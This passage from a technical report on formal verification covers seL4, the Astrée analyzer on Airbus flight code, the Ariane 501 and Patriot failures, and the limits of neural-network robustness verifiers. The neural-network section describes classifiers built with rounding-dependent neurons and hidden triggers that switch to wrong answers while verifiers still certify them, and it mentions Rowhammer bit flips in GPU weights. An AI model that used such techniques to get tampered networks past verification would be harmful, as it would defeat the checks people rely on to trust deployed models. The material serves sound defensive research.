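Researchers described Rowhammer in 2014. Unlike timing leaks, it changes the contents of memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and rapid, repeated access to one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to write.

The model assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. If a cell changes without a write, the commuting condition fails for the values themselves, and a program can violate even simple trace properties such as "this number never changes". Every theorem about seL4, including functional correctness, depends on this assumption, and Heiser accepts that under Rowhammer "all bets are off". Rowhammer gives an attacker some control over what changes, unlike cosmic rays, also listed in the seL4 assumptions, which strike at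 random.

The same problem affects the graphics processors that run neural networks. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, despite its memory's built-in defences, and showed that one user of a shared card could corrupt another user's data. SecurityWeek reports that a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition network's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

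Flipping one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, five bits give the power of two that scales the number, and flipping the highest of them can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A proof about the original network would still be valid, but it would not apply to the altered network now running on the card.

Nvidia confirmed the findings and issued an advisory about error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in each block and detect two, but it can miss larger errors.

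## Flight software checked by abstract interpretation

The seL4 proofs took years of work because people had to construct the arguments, which a computer then checked. With abstract interpretation, a computer also finds the argument if the property is simple enough, for example that a program never divides by zero. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory in 1977. Its best-known application, Astrée, analyses the flight-control software of Airbus airliners.

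### Calculating with intervals

A variable that depends on sensor readings can take too many values to test one by one. An abstract interpreter instead runs the program on descriptions of whole sets of values. One simple description is an interval, which gives only the lowest and highest possible values. Researchers also use interval rules to bound the outputs of neural networks.

The sets of actual program states make up the concrete domain, and the descriptions make up the abstract domain. Two functions connect them. The abstraction function α sends a set to its most precise description, so α({1, 4, 7}) = [1, 7]. The concretisation function γ sends a description to the set of everything that fits it, so for whole numbers γ([1, 7]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. The pair forms a Galois connection if, for every set S and description a,

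α(S) ⊑ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a),

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". It follows that S ⊆ γ(α(S)). Going to the abstract domain and back can add values, as it added 2, 3, 5 and 6 here, but can never lose any.

Each operation in the program needs an abstract version that works on descriptions. Let F turn the set of possible states before an operation into the set of possible states after it, and let F♯ be the abstract version. The local soundness condition is

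F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) for every a.

This one-way form of the commuting condition makes F♯ an over-approximation of F. The addition rule [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] satisfies it.

If every operation is locally sound, the analysis of the whole program is sound. For an operation F followed by an operation G, the proof takes one line:

G(F(γ(a))) ⊆ G(γ(F♯(a))) ⊆ γ(G♯(F♯(a))).

The first step uses the condition for F, and the second uses the condition for G. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both branches and merges the results into one description that covers both. The designers of an analyser therefore have to justify each of a limited list of operations only once, and the guarantee then extends to every program built from those operations.

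### A loop that runs for ever

Analyzing loops requires one more idea, because control software repeats the same steps for as long as the machine is on. In an example from École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a variable X starts at 5 and becomes 0.9X + 35 on every pass. Its values are 5, 39.5, 70.55 and so on, approaching 350.

To prove that X never overflows, the analyser looks for an interval a that contains 5 and that X cannot leave in one pass through the loop. If F♯ is the abstract version of one pass, a must satisfy F♯(a) ⊑ a. By local soundness, if X is in a before a pass, it is still in a afterwards, so it stays there however many passes the program makes.

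The exact set of reachable values is a fixed point, which means applying one pass to the whole set and adding the starting value gives the same set again. It is the smallest such set, and any interval that passes the test contains it.

Following the loop pass by pass gives [5, 39.5], then [5, 70.55], and the interval never stops growing. The Cousots solved this with widening, which replaces a bound that keeps moving with one much further out. The simplest version sets the bound to infinity. This guarantees that the analysis stops, but it is useless here because the bound remains infinite after another pass, so the analyser has to report a possible overflow.

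Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe a gentler version that moves the bound through a list of thresholds. With thresholds of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the loop takes two attempts:

| Upper bound tried | Upper bound after one more pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 × 100 + 35 = 125 | Too small, so try the next threshold |
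| 1,000 | 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 = 935 | X can never exceed 1,000 |

The analyser can then tighten the bound by making further passes without widening, a step called narrowing. The bound falls to 935, then 876.5, and approaches 350. Every intermediate bound is sound, so the analyser can stop whenever the bound is tight enough.

### The price of soundness

If x lies between 0 and 10, then x − x is always 0. Interval subtraction, however, takes the lowest value minus the highest and the highest minus the lowest:

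[0, 10] − [0, 10] = [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10].

This is the right answer for two unrelated variables, and an interval does not record how variables are related. Suppose the program next divides by x − x + 1. The divisor is always 1, but the computed interval is [−9, 11], which contains 0. The analyser therefore raises a false alarm about division by zero.

Whether a program can reach an error is undecidable in general, for the same reason as the halting problem, so any analyser that is sound and always finishes must be incomplete, meaning that it raises false alarms on some programs. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to check manually. An engineer who has to dismiss thousands of false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

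Designers reduce false alarms by adding more precise domains. The simplest remedy is to rewrite expressions algebraically before computing their ranges. For X between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives X − 0.2X a range of −0.2 to 1, but Astrée first simplifies the expression to 0.8X and gets the exact range, 0 to 0.8.

Other cases need a domain that records relations between variables. The octagon domain stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. After the assignment y := x, it stores x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, which together imply x = y. The time for octagon computations grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée uses octagons only for small groups of variables. For one program, Blanchet and colleagues used 2,600 groups of about four variables and found afterwards that only 400 had improved the result.

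Digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, needed a domain of their own. Such a filter computes each output from the previous two, X and Y, and a new input t:

X′ = aX − bY + t.

Take a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, and suppose the previous outputs are no larger than M in size. Intervals bound the next output by 1.5M + 0.7M + |t|, which is always more than M, so no finite interval passes the test. The real output stays bounded because the two terms partly cancel. Blanchet and colleagues proved that if 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and |t| ≤ T, then a pass cannot leave the region

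X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k, provided k ≥ (T/(1 − √b))².

The boundary of this region is an ellipse. If the inputs are no larger than 1, the ellipse limits this filter's output to about 13.8, before allowing for rounding.

### Astrée on Airbus code

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. Their main test program had about 10,000 global variables and 132,000 lines of C, most of them generated by another program. The test program repeatedly read its inputs, computed its outputs and waited for the next clock tick.

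The team chose to start with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm was false. They traced alarms to their causes and refined the analyser each time. A single change often removed dozens of alarms. The total fell from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 for some versions of the program.

By November 2003, according to the École Normale Supérieure, the static analyzer Astrée had proved automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero, reading past the end of an array and arithmetic overflow. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and used 300 megabytes of memory. Airbus later used Astrée on the A380 before that aircraft's first flight in 2005. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports zero false alarms on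 Airbus programs of up to a million lines, after a few hours of computation.

The code is about a hundred times the size of seL4, but Astrée proves much less about each line than was proved for seL4. Astrée's precision also comes from specialisation. According to the same 2012 paper, it accepts many C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently.

To be sound, Astrée also had to account for rounding. Flight computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so ordinary algebra can fail. For example, (x + a) − (x − a) should equal 2a. But if x is about 10³⁸ and a is 10²¹, neighbouring 32-bit numbers near x are about 10³¹ apart, so adding or subtracting a leaves x unchanged and the computer gets 0.

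Simplifying X − 0.2X to 0.8X is therefore not quite valid on a real machine. For each operation it simplifies, Astrée adds an error interval large enough to cover the worst rounding that the IEEE 754 floating-point standard allows. This works only if the compiler follows the standard and does not, for instance, merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction that rounds differently.

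Astrée's own arithmetic also rounds, so the analyser always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This could make an interval fail the loop test when it would only just pass with exact arithmetic, so Astrée makes its candidate intervals slightly wider than necessary.

### What the Airbus result leaves out

A program without run-time errors can still fly an aircraft badly. For example, software that held every control surface in a fixed position would pass the analysis. Astrée can also check other conditions, but only if engineers think to write them into the code.

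Absence of run-time errors is a property of each run separately, so if it holds for the over-approximation, it also holds for the C program. Extending the result to the aircraft requires several assumptions. Astrée analyses the source code, so the compiler and the processor have to follow the rules it assumes. Engineers need a separate analysis to show that each pass finishes before the next clock tick. Astrée is also a large program, and a bug in it could hide an alarm.

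Astrée was also built for programs that do one thing at a time. An extension called AstréeA handles software whose tasks run concurrently. *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR, says that after four years AstréeA could analyse 1.6 million lines of concurrent Airbus code, but with many alarms.

Users of Astrée also have to give it information about the world outside the program. Blanchet and colleagues supplied ranges for some hardware inputs and a maximum operating time. The time limit matters because a counter that goes up 100 times a second exceeds the largest signed 32-bit number after 248 days, so without a limit the analyser would have to report an overflow. These assumptions are reasonable, but analysing the code cannot confirm them. Two well-known failures of the 1990s show what happens when an assumed range or operating time is wrong.

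### Ariane 501: a range from the wrong rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

One function converted a 64-bit number, the "horizontal bias", into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The horizontal bias depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which is much higher early in flight for Ariane 5 than it was for Ariane 4, so the number no longer fitted. The software detected the error and, as its specification required, shut the unit down. The backup unit could not take over, because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer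 then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The function was useful only before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4 that did not apply to Ariane 5.

Engineers had already looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow during conversion. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin kept the values small. This was true of Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data.

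Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, reports that Polyspace, another analyser based on abstract interpretation, detected this error. But the result depends on the velocity range that the user gives. With Ariane 5's range, or with no range, a sound analyser must raise an alarm at the conversion. With Ariane 4's range, it could have proved the conversion safe. That proof would have been correct for any rocket that stayed within the range, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5, which exceeded it.

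An alarm without a range would also have added little to what the engineers knew, since they had already listed the conversion and decided it needed no protection. An analyser would have helped mainly by making them write the range down as an input, which a reviewer could have compared with the new trajectory. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the source code did not directly justify leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers. The Board also concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Ordinary testing would therefore have been enough with the correct trajectory, which any method would have needed.

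### The Patriot clock: an error that grew with time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, attributed the failure to an inaccurate time calculation.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011…), just as one third does in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers cut it short, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the loss reached 0.34 seconds. The GAO calculated how far this moved the area of sky in which the radar looked for the missile:

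| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The failure resulted from the lost digits combined with an incomplete software update. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and that almost all of the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than 2 millimetres. But programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, and had inserted it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted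 an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained. Using the old conversion everywhere would have been safer.

An analyser that looks only for run-time errors would have missed the problem. There was no overflow or division by zero, so it could correctly have reported no errors. To catch the problem, the engineers would have had to state the property that mattered, for example that the calculated time between two pulses is always within 0.05 seconds of the true time. They would also have needed a tool that compares the machine's arithmetic with exact arithmetic, such as Fluctuat, a separate analyser based on abstract interpretation.

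Plain intervals would not have been precise enough. Over 100 hours, each reading can be anywhere from 0 to 360,000 seconds, so interval subtraction would put their difference anywhere from −360,000 to 360,000 seconds, the same loss of information as in x − x. The analysis would have to record that both readings come from the same clock.

Even then, the result would depend on the assumed running time. The error grows by 0.0034 seconds an hour, so an analyst who assumed at most 8 hours could have proved that it stayed within the 0.05-second limit. An analyst who allowed 100 hours, or set no maximum, would have got an alarm. The Patriot's designers expected it to run only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed a loss of accuracy after 8 hours, but Army officials assumed other users did not run their systems that long.

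On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system took about a minute and reset the clock to zero. With a limit of 0.05 seconds, the calculation shows that the system needed a restart at least every 14 hours.

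## Neural-network verifiers and floating-point arithmetic

The Patriot's clock drifted because its computer could not store 0.1 exactly. A computer running a neural network also rounds, often millions of times for a single answer, yet most verifiers (programs that prove facts about neural networks) treat the arithmetic as exact. The difference rarely matters in ordinary networks, but a supplier can design a network so that rounding changes nearly every answer, and a verifier may still certify it.

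### Proving that a small change cannot alter the label

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the brightness of each pixel, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. Changes to the image too small for a person to notice can alter that output. A robustness verifier tries to prove that no change up to a chosen size can alter it.

Let the margin m(x) be the score of the original label minus the highest other score. For an original image x* and a largest allowed change ε, the verifier has to prove that

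m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

Testing every x is impossible. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and even three brightness values per pixel would give about 10³⁷⁴ images. The proof covers only one image and its neighbours and does not show that the label is right.

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A verifier can therefore carry bounds through the network one layer at a time, much as Astrée carries intervals through a program. This is bound propagation. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

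m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which does not prove that m is positive. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, although the two terms can never both be 1.

Better verifiers bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add these bounds, so m ≥ 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the network is robust.

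In larger networks even the straight lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. Here it could treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In the first case ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so m = 1.5 − x ≥ 0.5. The other case is symmetrical. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's sum, a ReLU network is a linear function, so enough splitting always determines whether the property holds. But 30 neurons can produce a billion cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

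α,β-CROWN combines the two techniques and runs them on graphics processors. It won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, and came first again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Why the deployed network is a different function

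These proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. An actual computer uses floating-point numbers, and the result of adding them depends on the order. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can store only every second whole number. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of these, and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Therefore

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

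A neuron may add hundreds or thousands of products. An ordinary processor might add them from left to right, while a graphics processor divides them among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The order of addition varies with the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). On some systems it also varies between runs, because it depends on which thread finishes first.

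Rounding can make a theorem that is true of real numbers false for a program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|, and over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 when x is 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is 15.000003.

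The network over the real numbers is thus a coarse description of the program that runs. If we read each stored number as the real number it represents, the commuting condition fails, though usually by a tiny amount.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact, real-number output. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

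A verifier's own calculations also round. Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as Astrée does, which secures theoretical soundness. One might expect this to cover the deployed program's rounding as well, but adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³ shows that it may not:

| Order of addition | Result in the deployed program | Interval that a verifier computes in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |
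| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |

A verifier that adds the small numbers first never needs to round, so its interval contains only the exact sum. However, a program that starts with 2⁵³ produces a result outside that interval.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier's interval contains the program's floating-point sum if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and at the same precision as the program. They also showed that if the verifier uses the order that gives the lowest possible result, its lower bound holds for every order, and if it uses the order that gives the highest, its upper bound does. Any other order carries no such guarantee, whichever way the computer rounds.

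The summation order that gives the lowest or highest result is hard to find. Adding the largest numbers first does not always give the lowest result, even though small numbers can then disappear through rounding. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general, but they have not proved it. Straight-line bounds do not help, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to intervals.

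### A network that works on one computer and fails on another

To test whether this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues took an MNIST classifier that other researchers had trained to be robust and added a few neurons whose output depends on how the computer rounds. They connected these neurons so that their output could switch the rest of the network to wrong answers. In some versions the switch depended on precision, and in three it depended on the order of addition.

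The altered networks labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. One network's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when the batch size was increased from 1 to 10 on the same graphics processor and library.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it refused to certify any of them:

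| What triggers the wrong answers | Where they appeared | Configurations that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Order, easiest case | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, middle case | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest case | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | At the chosen precision, 32-bit or 64-bit | 10 of 10 |

In the hardest ordering case, every verifier missed behaviour that some order of addition would produce, but none of the eight environments used such an order. The precision case and the middle ordering case are stronger evidence because the networks gave wrong answers in a tested environment.

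One can fairly defend the mathematics by saying that a verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic guarantees nothing about a 32-bit program, but a user who sees "verified robust" may not know that the result depends on the precision. The researchers believe the four configurations that caught the middle case did so by luck, because their theorems show that the methods do not guarantee catching it.

In earlier attacks, described in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) left a trained network unchanged and looked for images on which a verifier was wrong. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for a permitted change that changed the real program's answer. Each of the five software implementations they considered needed its own search, because each rounds differently. They also showed that an attacker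 who designs the network can mislead a less exact verifier more easily.

In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger that exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software. When Szász and colleagues tried that network on their verifiers, those that relied on bound propagation alone detected it. The 2025 attack would work even against a verifier that computed with perfect accuracy, because the verifier would be analysing the real-number network instead of the program.

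### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues deliberately amplified a rounding difference until it determined the output. Nothing in ordinary training favors such a mechanism, so a rounding error normally changes the label only if the margin is almost zero.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared ordinary and altered networks directly. Murray, who also worked on the seL4 confidentiality proof, tested a formally verified certifier that he had helped to develop and that computes in exact arithmetic. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. It certifies an image if

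m(x*) > Lε.

For example, if the margin is 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, no permitted change can reduce the margin by more than 1.5, so the label is safe. Since L is usually an overestimate, the resulting slack might also cover rounding.

Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image classifiers he tested, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes researchers normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no certified test image with a wrongly labelled neighbour. This suggests that there are none, but the search could have missed some.

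He then altered the networks so that large numbers inside them cancelled, leaving rounding errors. The networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier's results hardly changed. But the search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks, between 0.25 and 7.9 per cent of those issued.

In a further check on ordinary networks, Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C programs and reran the inputs that verifiers had reported as violations. For 206 of the 208 properties with reported violations, at least one violation still occurred. The check did not directly test for false certificates, but it suggests that rounding seldom changes the verdict on a network that nobody designed to exploit it.

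The risk therefore depends mainly on who made the network. A company can treat a real-number proof as good evidence about the program if it trained the classifier itself, but not if it downloaded the network from a stranger and is using the verifier to decide whether to trust it, a situation that Jia and Rinard describe.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to fix the order of every addition, along with the precision and the rounding rule, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Bound propagation is then practically sound, by the theorem about matching orders. But the proof may no longer apply if the graphics card, library or batch size changes. Fixing the order also slows computation somewhat, since parallel hardware gets part of its speed from rearranging sums.

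Another is to bound the rounding error for every order at once. For a neuron that adds n products, a standard result says that

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. (A tiny extra term covers numbers close to zero.) For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the bound is about 6, so it allows both 0 and 1. A verifier that uses it does not need to find the worst order.

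Murray used this bound to build a new certifier. It tracks the possible rounding error through the layers to get a limit E on its total effect, and certifies an image only if m(x*) > Lε + E. In the example above, the margin exceeds Lε by 0.5, so the image passes if E is 0.1 but not if it is 0.6. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and on the altered networks it certified nothing at the normal sizes.

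Allowing for rounding costs some genuine certificates. Murray recovered part of the loss by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit results differed:

| Data | Certified if arithmetic were exact | Certified with rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
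| HIGGS particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Certifying an input takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The 32-bit version of ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, could verify at most 0.02 per cent of images on four of the five image classifiers Murray tried.

This is the best answer so far to Szász and colleagues, who knew of no practically sound verifier, but it has limits. The certifier accepts only networks whose layers are all fully connected, so Murray could not apply it directly to their altered network, which has convolutional layers. A proof checker has verified the theory for left-to-right addition, but the extension to other orders relies on the textbook result. The certifier itself is an unverified Python program. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error bound is too large to certify anything. The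 theory also does not yet cover the special operations of many AI chips.

Engineers can also avoid floating-point numbers by using a fixed-point network, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small unit, such as 1/256. Adding such numbers is the same as adding integers, so it is exact in any order unless the total becomes too large to store (overflow). Multiplication still rounds, but by a limited amount. Jia and Rinard mention this option, as do Szász and colleagues. Engineers have to rule out overflow. Rounding the weights to the nearest unit also changes the network, so the proof must be about the converted network, which may be less accurate.

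The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the mathematical network and its program the implementation gap, and argues that methods from programming-language research could help close it. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not specify the order of operations, so a verifier has to start from code that does.

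General software verifiers can analyse such code, but they perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks in C, from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters, with 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the tasks correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 tasks.

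Even a correct proof about C code would not cover the compiler, which can reorder sums under some settings, or the hardware, where Rowhammer can change the weights in memory.

### Competition rules and the largest networks

Because of rounding, the organisers of the annual competition have also had to decide what counts as a correct answer. Under the old rules, a reported violation could miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both would be right. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026 the input has to meet its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output then misses the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. This makes the verdicts reproducible,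 but the organisers acknowledge that it does not settle borderline cases for any other software.

Most entrants, including α,β-CROWN, assume real arithmetic, according to Murray. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is advertised as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but Murray describes its method as a remedy for rounding in the verifier's own calculations.

Verifiers handle smaller networks as they account for more of the computer's behaviour. Murray cites a 2026 system that certifies image classifiers with a billion parameters, using Lipschitz constants and assuming real arithmetic. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its tasks ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values,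 and its inclusion does not mean that any tool solved the hardest ones. Murray's certifier, which allows for rounding, handled a network with about 4 million weights. On C code, ESBMC timed out on most networks with more than a few hundred parameters.

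## Total cholesterol and the theory of causal abstraction

A neural-network verifier proves what a program will output for certain inputs, but doctors and policymakers usually want to know what will happen if they change something. A coarse description can predict an undisturbed system perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of changing it. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse description is also right about the effects of changes, and total cholesterol is one of its standard examples.

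### One number with two opposite effects

Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider a hypothetical case in which LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Suppose a patient's risk score is 2·LDL − HDL, and a doctor asks what will happen if the patient's total becomes 200:

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
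|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The instruction "set total cholesterol to 200" therefore has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines call it an ambiguous manipulation. It violates the commuting condition just as the "either" map on rule 128 does, because two fine states share a coarse description but lead to different results.

Their own version uses probabilities. LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and the total is medium if exactly one is high. A person with a medium total has an 80 per cent chance of heart disease if LDL is the high one, but only 10 per cent if HDL is. With their figures for how common each level is, about 48 per cent of the population has heart disease, so giving everyone a medium total could make the disease much more or much less common. Among people who already have a medium total, about 61 per cent have the disease. An insurer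 could safely use that figure to predict claims, but a doctor could not use it to choose a diet, because the effect of a diet depends on which kind of cholesterol it changes.

A randomised trial would not expose the problem. If everyone in the treatment group follows the same diet, the trial gives a clear result for that diet, and nothing in the data warns that another diet with the same effect on the total would do the opposite. According to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, early experiments on total cholesterol did conflict, some finding that a higher total increased heart disease and others that it reduced it. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that an honest answer would be the full range of possible effects, or "can't tell". (The real biology is less tidy than the example, since drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent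 heart attacks.)

A total can also be a well-defined cause. In another of their examples, a medium total gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but it still has no definite effect on a second disease that depends only on HDL.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each one is determined by others. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model. The cholesterol model is

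LDL = U₁, HDL = U₂, Risk = 2·LDL − HDL,

where the exogenous variables U₁ and U₂ stand for genes, diet and everything else that the model does not explain.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting LDL to 100 replaces LDL = U₁ with LDL = 100, and the third equation then gives the new risk. Setting the risk to 100 would leave LDL and HDL unchanged, because changing an effect does not change its causes. By contrast, a doctor who observes that a patient's risk is low has evidence that the patient's LDL is low.

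A modeller may also list which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and no accessible switch, where a person can remove a bulb but cannot turn one on. Whether a coarse model is sound can depend on this list. If every patient has an HDL of 50 and doctors can change only LDL, then

Risk = 2(Total − 50) − 50 = 2·Total − 150,

and total cholesterol predicts the effect of every allowed intervention exactly. The model fails as soon as someone invents a drug that changes HDL.

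### Two routes to one answer

To compare a fine model with a coarse one, start with a fine intervention, such as setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50, and follow two routes:

1. Carry out the intervention in the fine model, which gives a risk of 250. Then translate the resulting state into coarse terms, as a total of 200 and a risk of 250.
2. Translate the intervention into coarse terms, as "set the total to 200". Then carry it out in the coarse model and read off the risk.

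The coarse model is sound for the allowed interventions if both routes always give the same result. Here they cannot, because the first route gives a risk of 250 or 100, depending on the mixture, while the second always gives the same risk.

In symbols, let M(u, i) be the state of a model M with exogenous values u after an intervention i, and write L for the fine (low) level and H for the coarse (high) level. The condition is

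τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

The abstraction map τ translates states, τ_U translates exogenous values and ω translates interventions. These maps extend the commuting condition P(f(x)) = g(P(x)), introduced at the start of this report, to systems that people intervene on.

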